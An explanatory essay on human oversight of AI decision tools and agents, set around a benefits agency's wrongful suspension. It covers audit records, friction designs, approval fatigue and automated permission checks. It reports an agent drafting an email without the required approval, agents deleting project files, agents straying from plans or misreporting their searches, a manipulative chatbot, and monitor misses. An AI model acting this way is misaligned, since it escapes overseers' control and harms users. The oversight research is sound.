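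*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes Decision2Care, a system for emergency medicine. At each step, the system assigns a probability to every option for a set question. It logs the question, the information available, the probabilities and the rule it applied. Reviewers can remove a piece of evidence and run the case again. In 546 past hospital admissions, the system was confident but wrong four times, and the researchers traced each error to a single imaging report. Without that report, it reached the correct diagnosis in three of the four.

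A doctor could use this log to question the report that mattered most. But both systems record what the software relied on, which doesn't show what the person thought. So the agency should let the software fill in its own part of the record and leave the officer's part blank until the officer types in it. If officers are allowed to polish their wording with AI, the record should keep their original text and mark what the AI added.

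### Two records of the same suspension

Suppose the agency introduces such a record and the officer still suspends the woman's payment by mistake. The table compares a poor record of that decision with a good one.

| Field | Poor record | Good record | What the good entry would help to prove at an appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker | Staff number | Staff number, personal login, authority to refuse without a supervisor | Who decided, and that they had formal power to refuse |
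| Recommendation | "Suspend" | "Suspend: no review form on record. This system checks labels and does not read documents." | The officer had notice of the system's weakness |
| View before the recommendation | None | "Unsure. She returned all her earlier forms." | The officer had doubts of their own |
| Documents opened | None listed | Medical folder, two minutes; 11 other documents unopened (logged automatically) | What the officer had a chance to see |
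| Reason | "Reviewed and agreed" | "No form in the medical folder. I did not search elsewhere because I had 90 cases left." | What the officer relied on, and why the search stopped |
| What would reverse the decision | None | "Proof that she returned the form by 1 May" | The returned form is enough to restore the payment |
| Reversibility | None | "Payment stops in 14 days. Any officer can cancel before then." | The agency had time to correct the mistake |

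The woman should win her appeal with either record once somebody finds the form. With the good record, she might not need to appeal, because her suspension letter could tell her exactly what proof to send within the 14 days.

The records differ more on blame. A careful officer might write "Reviewed and agreed" after twenty minutes, or a careless one after six seconds. With the poor record, the agency could still point to the staff number and the officer to the software. The good record shows that the officer looked in the obvious place, had doubts, and stopped for lack of time. That is strong evidence against whoever set the caseload, particularly if other officers wrote the same thing. It doesn't entirely clear the officer, who had formal authority to refuse but suspended the payment with the doubt unresolved.

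The officer has to write only three of these entries: the first view, the reason and what would reverse the decision. If that takes three minutes per case, two hundred cases would take ten hours, which is more than a working day. Writing them only for suspensions, at perhaps twenty a day, would take one hour. The agency would have to reduce the caseload to make room for that hour, or the entries would soon resemble those in the Saudi hospitals.

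The agency would also have to decide how to treat an honest entry. The most valuable sentence in the good record is the officer's admission that they did not search the other folders. If the agency disciplines the first officer who makes such an admission, the others will go back to writing "reviewed and agreed".

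## Does friction before acceptance make people decide for themselves?

In the good record of the wrongful suspension, the officer wrote "Unsure. She returned all her earlier forms" before seeing the recommendation. That entry is useful evidence later, but writing it also adds friction, because the officer has to think about the claimant before seeing the software's answer. Designers who add friction usually hope it will make people judge each case themselves.

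Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes them as interventions at the moment of decision that interrupt quick, rule-of-thumb thinking and make a person reason more carefully. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. The theory is that people seldom examine each AI recommendation and instead form a general view of whether the AI is any good. The table shows how six kinds of friction might work in the benefits agency.

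| Form of friction | What the officer would do | What the log could show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Answering first | Read the file, enter "suspend" or "continue", then see the recommendation and keep or change the answer | The officer's first view and any change |
| Delayed advice | Wait 30 seconds with the file open before the recommendation appears | That the officer had the time, but not how they used it |
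| Advice on request | Decide alone, or press a button to see the recommendation | Whether the officer asked |
| Partial explanation | See part of the system's reasoning and work out the rest | Little, unless the officer has to enter the missing part |
| Counter-argument | Read the best case against suspension before accepting | That the screen displayed the objection |
| Question | Answer a question such as "Where else could the form be?" | The answer |

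### A test with plates of food

Buçinca and her co-authors tested three of these designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replaced it with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. In two ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. In the three forcing designs, participants had to answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice. Some participants also worked without any AI.

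When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice from the start chose the wrong ingredient it recommended 64 percent of the time and the right one only 8 percent of the time. With the forcing designs, these figures were 48 and 27 percent. People without AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time, so the forcing designs recovered slightly less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice.

Across all questions, however, friction made no significant difference. Participants picked the right ingredient 57 percent of the time with it and 56 percent without it. Since friction helped them when the AI was wrong, it presumably made them slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The three forcing designs also performed too similarly to tell which was best.

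Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. The evidence is mainly a correlation, in which people who said they would like to use a system often also tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. On average, participants rated the forcing designs 3.62 out of 5 on that question and the ordinary designs 3.78, a difference that could be chance. They found the forcing designs more complex. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes a researcher, Riva, who expects professionals in high-stakes fields to tolerate friction better than consumers, who typically abandon systems that demand mental effort. However, a benefits officer who can't abandon the agency's software can still click through it without thinking.

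Friction also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking increased their rate of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent, while the rest went from 3 to 6 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But both groups got much better at picking the ingredient to remove. Friction may therefore help most people notice a mistake but help fewer of them find the best alternative. For a benefits officer, noticing the mistake might be enough if rejecting the recommendation keeps the payment going.

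### Telling people to check

A simpler approach is to tell people to check the system's advice. Skitka tested this in a second cockpit experiment with 144 students, who flew as 48 solo pilots and 48 two-person crews. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the monitoring aid. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid against their instruments and told another that they had to. A third group also had to check, but first learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

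Of these measures, only teaching crews about the errors they were likely to make significantly reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed (commission errors). Crews who had heard only that they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong instructions, and those who had to check followed 3.31. Crews who had learned about the errors still followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group.

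The teaching did not reduce omission errors. People can check a wrong instruction because it appears on the screen, but they get no prompt when the aid misses an event. The "Verify" label appeared with both good and bad instructions, so it did not help people tell which ones deserved attention.

The second crew member had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the instruments, which may explain why their presence helped so little. But if an agency required a second officer's signature, that officer would probably have their own caseload too. The experiment could also have missed modest benefits because it divided 96 crews among twelve combinations of conditions.

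### Advice that comes late

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested friction with a real, far more accurate AI model. In three experiments, 80, 77 and 86 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The model judged 92.5 percent of the pairs correctly. Delaying some or all of its help did not significantly change participants' overall accuracy in any of the experiments.

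In the first, participants could request the AI's answer, and did so for about 27 percent of the pairs. They followed it more often when they requested it than when it appeared automatically. They apparently asked when unsure, which made it hard for them to reject a wrong answer. When they didn't ask, they avoided some of the AI's mistakes but also missed correct advice that would have helped.

In the second experiment, people always saw the AI's verdict and could request a score for how similar the faces were. They mostly asked for the score when they already doubted the verdict, and were then less likely to follow it, including when it was right.

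In the last experiment, participants answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They kept their correct answer 84 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, but also kept their wrong answer 41 percent of the time when the AI was right. Kokje and colleagues conclude that delayed advice can reduce reliance on wrong advice, but that people also disregard more correct advice. They think this trade-off may be worthwhile in high-risk settings such as passport control.

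Their totals for the last experiment suggest a different problem. When the AI was wrong, participants' final answers matched its answer about 38 percent of the time with this design, compared with about 28 percent when they saw its advice immediately. In roughly two-thirds of the matches with this design, the participant had made the same mistake independently, so no disagreement prompted them to look again. Participants did refuse correct advice less often than when they saw it immediately (4.0 percent against 5.6 percent, counted over all the pairs), because most had already answered correctly.

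The same thing could happen in the benefits agency. An officer might look only in the medical folder, find no form, and enter "suspend". The system also found no form under that label, so its answer would match, but the match is reassuring only if the officer looked somewhere the system did not.

### Where friction has not helped

Friction has worked less well for judgements about psychiatric patients. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) with 373 participants. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on decisions about patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. This may be because thinking longer about a patient does not reveal whether they will become violent, whereas looking harder at a photograph of a meal may show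 that it contains pasta.

Changing the advice itself may work better in such cases. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts chose between medical and police help for people in mental health crises. Their choices were unbiased without AI, but recommendations from a biased algorithm led them to choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the algorithm gave descriptive flags instead, their choices remained unbiased. The benefits system could display "no form under the expected label" instead of "suspend", without adding a step.

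Questions have produced mixed results. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people in one experiment distinguished good reasoning from bad more accurately when an AI presented its assessment as a question than when it explained the assessment directly. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions on a longer task. Their 214 participants reviewed AI-generated plans and drafts for jobs such as summarising a news article, and three of the five plans contained an error the researchers had planted. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step failed or changed, and a third did both. The control group just clicked "Proceed".

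People who considered assumptions missed significantly fewer of the planted errors than those who considered what might change. However, no group did significantly better than the control group, who clicked "Proceed". In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question was even associated with less accurate feedback than the control. Ghosh and colleagues recommend questions about assumptions, but their results hardly support choosing them over no question. Participants found the combination of both questions the most helpful, so their opinions were a poor guide to what reduced errors.

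Making people write may not help either. Poonsiriwong and her co-authors had 150 people plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes used manipulative tactics, such as flattery. A brief, well-timed warning reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 71.7 to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from the share without a warning. With only 30 people in each group, the experiment cannot establish that writing made the warning less effective, but there was no sign that it helped.

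The evidence on partial explanations is more encouraging. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested them with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, although complete ones reduced it more, according to Poonsiriwong and colleagues. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite five experiments with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. The effort of checking may matter more than the choice of friction. In the overloaded office, opening the full file takes five minutes, and a thoughtful question on the screen would not shorten that.

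### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend reflection machines, which run alongside a decision support system and question its user instead of giving a second recommendation. In the benefits agency, one might ask "Which folders did you search for the form?" or point out that the claimant had returned every earlier form on time. It could also step in only at certain moments, for example after an officer had accepted twenty suspensions in a row.

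The philosophers Stefan Buijsman and Herman Veluwenkamp propose giving users defeaters, which are information that undermines a reason for believing something. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the system's answer is wrong, such as the returned form. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the system is unreliable in this case, though its answer may still be right. An example is a note that the file contains eleven scanned documents whose labels nobody has checked. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that designers work out how a system can fail and build defeaters for those failures, and they use a Dutch tax agency's risk-scoring system as their example.

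Defeaters have an advantage over the word "Verify" because designers can reserve them for doubtful cases, and they tell the officer what to check. Skitka's results give the idea some indirect support, since students made fewer commission errors after learning about specific ways of going wrong. But designers can build defeaters only for failures they anticipate. Officers who get used to seeing them might also treat a screen without one as proof that the case is safe, which would lead to new omission errors. The experiment with AI writing plans is a good reason to test the questions reflection machines ask before relying on them.

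### Better decisions and decisions of one's own

People often say that friction improves decisions and gives a person a stronger claim to own them. These experiments tested only whether it improves decisions. The researchers counted how many ingredients people got right, how many faces they matched, how many errors they missed and how many wrong instructions they followed. Some also asked about trust, confidence or mental effort. Ghosh and her co-authors asked about participants' sense of agency, but people can feel in control of a task without being responsible for its outcome. The claim about ownership therefore rests mostly on argument.

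Making better decisions and making them for oneself do not always go together. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, people whom the AI restricted to a single option chose better but felt less responsible. In the face-matching experiment, participants who replaced a wrong first answer with the AI's correct one were no more confident than those who ended up wrong. They made better decisions, but it would be strange to say that the decisions were more their own. An officer who answers first can also misread a document, reject good advice and make a bad decision that is entirely their own.

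Answering first probably supports ownership best. The officer has to form a view without the system's help, and the log records that view and any later change. This works only if the officer has time to read the file. An officer with two hundred cases a day could enter "suspend" every time, and the log would contain two hundred first views that were not really judgements.

A compulsory wait gives much weaker support, because the officer could spend it thinking about something else. Friction of this kind can still make someone easier to blame without making them more likely to be right, because the agency could argue that the officer had 30 seconds to reflect and accepted the recommendation anyway.

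### What friction costs

A 30-second wait on each of two hundred cases takes 100 minutes out of an eight-hour day. Officers might use the wait to read the file, but if opening a file takes five minutes, 30 seconds is too short. Friction may also lose its effect with repetition. Poonsiriwong and her co-authors cite research in which people gradually stopped noticing repeated security warnings, although changing the warnings' appearance slowed this. It would make sense for the agency to reserve friction, like written reasons, for suspensions.

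Friction can also make people reject good advice, which is harder to see. Suppose the system recommends 1,000 suspensions, of which 950 are correct. Without friction, officers let through 40 of the 50 wrongful suspensions and block 10 correct ones, making 50 errors. With friction, they let through 25 wrongful suspensions and block 50 correct ones, making 75 errors. Friction lowers their overall accuracy from 95 to 92.5 percent, but 15 fewer people wrongly lose their payments.

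An agency could reasonably prefer the second result, so it should not dismiss friction just because overall accuracy did not change in the experiments with food and faces. Overall accuracy counts every mistake equally, but few agencies should treat all mistakes as equally bad.

### Planting errors to find out

The agency cannot learn from its ordinary records how many bad recommendations its officers miss, because nobody has noticed most of those mistakes. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues proposed reliance drills in 2024 to deal with this problem. In a drill, an organisation plants errors in AI advice and measures whether people catch them. Airport security already does something similar by inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. The benefits agency could run a drill as follows:

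1. Choose closed cases in which the correct answer is certain, and change the claimants' details.
2. Attach a wrong recommendation to some cases and a correct one to others.
3. Put the cases into officers' normal queues, with a safeguard so that they cannot affect a real payment.
4. Randomly assign officers to work with or without the friction.
5. Compare how often each group rejects the wrong recommendations and how often it accepts the correct ones.

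If officers who answer first reject 24 of 40 planted errors and the others reject 10 of 40, the friction is probably making people decide for themselves. If both groups reject 10, it is probably just slowing them down, and the agency should look at the caseload instead. The test also needs correct recommendations, because otherwise officers could score perfectly by rejecting everything. An organisation could test approval prompts for AI agents in much the same way.

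Officers who know about the drills may look for planted cases and be more careful than usual, which is good for claimants but makes the results better than they would be in ordinary work. The agency can also plant only the kinds of error it already knows about. And because a drill measures what officers do, it cannot show whether they regard the decisions as their own.

The drill can, however, help settle whether it is fair to blame an officer. If nine out of ten officers accept a planted suspension with a mislabelled form in the file, it is hard to call the officer who accepted the real one unusually careless. The head of the agency, who should have received the drill's results, could not easily plead ignorance either.

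## When does approving an AI agent's actions become a rubber stamp?

An AI agent can ask its user for permission dozens of times in one session, and each approval records the user as having authorized an action. An approval is a rubber stamp if the user would have given it no matter what the agent asked to do.

### How agents ask for permission

Suppose the benefits agency replaces its software with an agent that reviews files, writes to claimants and stops payments. The agent could ask the officer before each action, or present a plan for the day's work and start once the officer approves it. Or the officer could set standing rules, such as that the agent may always send reminder letters, must ask before suspending a payment, and may never delete a document. Many agents also offer an automated check, in which another AI model reviews each action and blocks those that look dangerous.

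*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automated check that users could barely see or control. The Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval", apparently because it treated the user's request as permission. Anyone who later looked only at the settings would wrongly conclude that a person had approved the draft. The tests date from May and June 2026, and commercial agents change quickly.

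### How often people say yes

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of requests to take a single action but reject 39 percent of plans. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the 39 percent does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch.

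To find out what people miss when they approve an AI agent's actions, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. This decline in attention as requests pile up is called approval fatigue.

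The testers worked in a test environment and might have reviewed more carefully if their own files had been at risk. The decline may also have occurred partly because people who click without reading reach 50 prompts sooner. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. It therefore had a commercial reason to find that people review badly.

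Developers describe themselves as more careful. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 20.6 percent said they approved by default, and 33.6 percent said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overrate their own diligence, but 76.6 percent said they look more closely at requests to change or delete files or to gain extra privileges, so real users may do better than the testers on the requests that matter most.

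Poor review has contributed to real losses. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and traced 105 partly to how users reviewed the agent's actions. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent proceed without prompts. In 31, some of which were also among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a script may show only the script's name, not the harmful code in it. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project. People mostly report things that went wrong, so these figures do not show how often prompts fail.

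### What a logged approval proves

If 13.6 percent of testers refused the dangerous command, 86.4 percent approved it. Users approve about 97 percent of ordinary requests, so the ratio of the first approval rate to the second is 0.89. If people approved dangerous and ordinary commands equally often, the ratio would be 1, and an approval would give no information about which kind of command it was. A ratio near 0 would make an approval strong evidence that the command was safe.

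Suppose an agent requests 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. People approve about 86 of the dangerous ones and 9,603 of the others. Dangerous actions make up 1 percent of the requests and still about 0.9 percent of the approvals. A logged approval is therefore almost no evidence that anyone judged the action safe. A refusal is more informative, because people refuse dangerous commands about four and a half times as often as ordinary ones.

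This illustrative calculation combines two data sets. The 86.4 percent comes from paid testers in a test environment, and the 97 percent comes from real users, whose requests must have included a few dangerous ones. An approval may still identify who could have stopped the action, and that person may have read the request carefully. But an organisation cannot prove human judgement just by showing a long list of approvals.

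### Showing what the action will do

An approval prompt usually describes only the next step, and sometimes the problem lies in earlier ones. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. The agent later asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

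Their proposed approval screen follows four principles, which the benefits agency could apply to a suspension:

1. Restate what the user originally asked for, word for word. The officer would see the instruction "Suspend only claimants who have not returned the form."
2. Show the exact action that will take place, taken from an independent record and not from the agent's description. If the details change after approval, the system has to check again.
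3. State the combined consequence of this action and the earlier steps, such as "The agent searched one folder. Approving will stop this claimant's payment."
4. Link each statement to its evidence, and show missing evidence as missing. The officer could open the list of documents and see that the agent never read eleven of them.

The researchers compared this screen with three others. Each of 80 volunteers used one of the four screens to decide whether to approve 12 requests. Half of the 960 requests broke the user's instructions. The ratio in the table is the approval rate for unsafe requests divided by the rate for legitimate ones.

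| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Ratio | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 0.60 | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 0.48 | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 0.37 | 38.6 s |
| The same facts with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 0.28 | 33.2 s |

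Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. It is uncertain whether stating the consequence helped further. The adjusted difference between the last two screens was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Both screens did equally badly when the problem depended on a chain of several steps, with 7 of 30 unsafe requests approved.

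About half the requests participants saw were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay suspicious. A reviewer who sees one unsafe request a month may not have that reason, so the ratios would probably be worse in ordinary work. As Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, the screen also creates a new risk, because a confident but wrong summary could mislead people who would otherwise have checked.

### How many requests can one person judge?

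More oversight can make a system less safe if it exhausts the overseer. Turan (2026) simulates this in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. In the simulation, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests judges the first 25 perfectly. Each further request lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by two percentage points, down to a minimum of 20 percent. At the 45th request, the chance is 60 percent.

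In the simulation, an automated guard scores 125 actions for risk, allows those with low scores, and sends the rest to the reviewer. Dangerous actions run without review if the guard sends too few, but if it sends too many, the reviewer tires and lets dangerous ones through. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the best policy was to send 64 percent of the actions. Even then, 42 percent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57 percent when the guard sent everything. For a reviewer with a capacity of 50, the best share to send rose to 72 percent.

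The result follows largely from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way, as Turan acknowledges, and no human reviewers took part. The Anthropic experiment supports the idea that attention declines, but its testers caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands even early on, which conflicts with the assumption that people start out perfect. If real reviewers are that weak when fresh, an agency that only cuts the number of prompts will still have poor reviewers. It also has to give them a reason to check each action and useful information to check it with.

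### Rules that people write for themselves

Standing rules could reduce the load by settling some decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as handling email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including attempts to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read private messages.

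One group approved or refused each action individually. In the second, an automated check handled some actions and referred the rest to the participants. The third group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. The rule writers blocked 40 percent of the overreaching actions, compared with 60 percent in the first group. After adjustment, the gap was 20 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 8 to 32. The rule writers also blocked less than the group with the automated check, but that difference could be due to chance.

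Most of the rules only postponed the decision, since participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the overreaching actions then appeared as prompts, these participants approved 66.8 percent, compared with 40.3 percent in the case-by-case group. People had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead under the rules. Yet the rule writers felt about as much in control as the other participants.

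It is unclear why the rule writers approved so much. Writing rules may have given them a false sense of safety. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because people who chose "never" for a category received no prompts about it, so the prompts went to more permissive people. Some approvals may also have been sincere. All 31 rule writers whom the assistant asked about phoning the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, which many travellers would welcome. The experiment is therefore a reason not to assume that people are protected just because they wrote rules. It is weaker evidence against rules that decide something, which only 26 of the 140 did.

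### Who answers for an automated approval?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making its automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The check allows routine actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

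Replacing an approval prompt that people barely read with an automated check may well make users safer. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, which uses such a check. However, users had mostly chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

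Contracts tend to leave responsibility with the user. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, compared the documentation of four coding agents with their providers' terms. The terms of one, Cursor, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions. But Cursor also offers a product that evaluates code changes against criteria the user sets once, and records the result as an approval. The record looks the same whether a person or the software made the judgement. In the documents they collected, Farrag and Saber found no record that would show a user had done the evaluation the terms require.

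According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no legal regime yet divides responsibility between the model's provider, the organisation that deploys the agent and the human reviewer. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes that a user's liability should depend on whether they controlled or knowingly approved the means the agent chose. For example, someone who asks an agent to arrange speaking access at Davos has not approved a five-figure sponsorship deal. But if they knowingly gave the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, they may have to bear part of the loss.

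This is a sensible test, and it suggests that the three parties who could have prevented the harm are responsible for different things. A user who deliberately turns on auto mode for a risky task is responsible for that choice and for any careless instruction. A user who opens a new session with auto mode on by default has chosen much less, even after seeing a notice about it. An organisation's administrator can set the default for everyone or turn auto mode off, and should be responsible for whether auto mode suits the systems the agent can reach. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, so an administrator who let an agent stop benefit payments in auto mode would need a good explanation.

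The vendor should be responsible for the default it chose, the check it built and the check's failures. It should also tell customers about those failures, since it has the best information about how often they happen. Anthropic published its error rates, so administrators have less excuse for ignoring them. But the vendor still bears some of the responsibility, because customers have no way to improve the check.

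A notice to employees may not settle who is responsible for an AI agent's actions. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) describes a tool that finds AI agents on work computers. Its developers removed a sentence telling employees that they remained responsible for whatever an agent did, because it may misstate the law in some countries. In France, for instance, the employer answers to third parties for its employees' acts.

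### Deciding on plans and limits

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the burden of oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who have to supervise the agent while doing their own work. If people can judge only a few requests well, it makes sense to ask them about the most important ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that approving each action is already under strain, and lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives.

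People seem to engage more with plans, as the 39 percent rejection rate suggests. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming the agent's work at intermediate points, rather than only at the end, shortened tasks by 13.54 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. But these results concern speed and preference, and people can rubber-stamp plans too. In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or went straight past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the finished code or undo it.

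The researchers then built a tool that separates a plan into assumptions, decisions and tests, each of which the developer can challenge. A study of 16 developers compared it with ordinary plan review. With the tool, developers made more changes to what the software should do and how to verify it, felt more in control and took longer. The study does not show that they would catch dangerous plans more often.

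Even someone who reads an agent's plans carefully cannot catch every mistake. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan will not see an error in a low-level detail. An officer might reasonably approve the plan "suspend everyone whose form is missing", and the agent would still stop the payment of the woman whose form a clerk had mislabelled. Agents also depart from their plans, which happened frequently in an analysis of 16,991 agent runs cited by Felder and colleagues.

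The agency therefore also needs limits that the agent cannot change. It could cap suspensions per day and stop the agent from deleting documents. It could also hold the agent's work in a queue until someone accepts it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this for coding agents. The agent works without interruption on a provisional version of the files, and the user reviews the actual changes before they become final. The system still asks during the task about access to sensitive files, because reading a secret cannot be undone. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions.

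In the benefits agency, the head would set the limits and answer for them, and an officer would review each proposed suspension before it took effect. The officer would judge only suspensions, because they can put someone in hospital, and could see what the agent had done in each case. The daily cap on suspensions has to match the time the officer has to review them. If reading a file takes five minutes, an officer who spends four hours a day on reviews can judge 48 suspensions. With a cap of 200, the officer would go back to approving suspensions in six seconds.

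## What must an audit trail record, and what can it prove?

The cap on suspensions, the agent's permissions and the officer's review help an investigator only if the agency can later show what they were on the day in question. An audit trail can supply that evidence. Its designers have to decide what it records and how to stop anyone, including agency staff, from secretly changing it.

### What to record

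The table lists what the agency would need to record about a suspension that its software recommended.

| What to record | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Login, role and power to refuse | Who decided, and with what formal authority? | Whether someone else used the login, or refusing carried a penalty |
| Software version, settings and thresholds | Which system made the recommendation? | Why it behaved that way |
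| Inputs, including the documents the software searched | What did the software have to go on? | Whether the inputs were true |
| The recommendation as the screen displayed it | What could the officer see? | Whether the officer read it |
| Documents opened, and for how long | What did the officer check? | What the officer took in |
| The decision and its time | What did the officer do, and how quickly? | Whether the officer judged the case |
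| The officer's signed reasons | What did the officer claim to rely on? | Whether those were the real reasons |
| Later corrections, reversals and support access | Did anyone change the decision or the record? | Changes made outside the system |

Jankov and Piernot (2026) write in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but leave out the model version, the prompt, the configuration and the thresholds. They add that suppliers update or replace the models they host, so a system's behaviour may change between spring and autumn. Suppose the vendor fixed the labelling problem in July. An investigator who ran the woman's June case through the software in September would get the right answer, and might wrongly conclude that the officer had ignored it.

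The agency should store the screen as the officer saw it, for a similar reason. If it saves only the recommendation and later rebuilds the page with newer software, the investigator will see the new layout, which may include a warning the officer never saw.

### Following an agent's authority back to a person

An AI agent puts more steps between a person's decision and its effect, so the log also has to record who gave the agent its powers. Each grant of authority should state who gave it, who or what received it, which actions it covers, when it expires, and whether the recipient may pass it on. In the benefits agency, the chain behind one stopped payment might look like this:

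1. The head of the agency authorises the agent to propose up to 48 suspensions a day for each officer, but not to carry them out.
2. A manager assigns the agent all claimants whose review forms were due in May.
3. The agent hands the file search to another agent, which may read documents but not change them.
4. An officer approves the suspension of one claimant.
5. The payment system stops the payment and records which approval it relied on.

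If every entry includes the number of the entry that authorised it, an investigator can start from the stopped payment and work back to the head. The payment system should refuse any request with a missing link, and no agent should be able to pass on more power than it has. Otherwise, the agent in step 3 could gain permission to delete documents without anyone having decided to allow it.

The chain also helps settle who owes whom an explanation. Cranefield and Oren discuss Lindberg's account of accountability, in which someone who delegates decision-making power may ask the recipient to justify how they used it, and may take the power back. An agency can withdraw an agent's permissions, but that hardly penalizes the software. The manager or head who granted those permissions therefore has to explain why the agent had them.

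The systems an agent uses should log its actions, so that the log doesn't rely on the agent's own account. The document store should record which files the agent opened, and the payment system should record which payments the agent stopped. An agent could report that it had searched the whole file when it had opened only one folder, and the reasons it gives may not be its real ones. The agency can also keep the agent's explanation, labeled as the agent's claim. The agent should have no permission to edit or delete the log.

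Reviewers can also use a stored case to test an explanation, by removing some of the evidence and running the case again. When Bao and colleagues left out two blood test results, lipase and amylase, their system's accuracy fell by 54 percentage points in patients with pancreatitis, whereas removing the imaging reports or routine blood tests made no difference. This requires the original inputs and the same version of the model, and an agency that rents its software may have neither.

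### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log is weak evidence if someone can rewrite it after the woman is in hospital. Engineers can make changes detectable with a hash function, which turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the new record and on the fingerprint before it:

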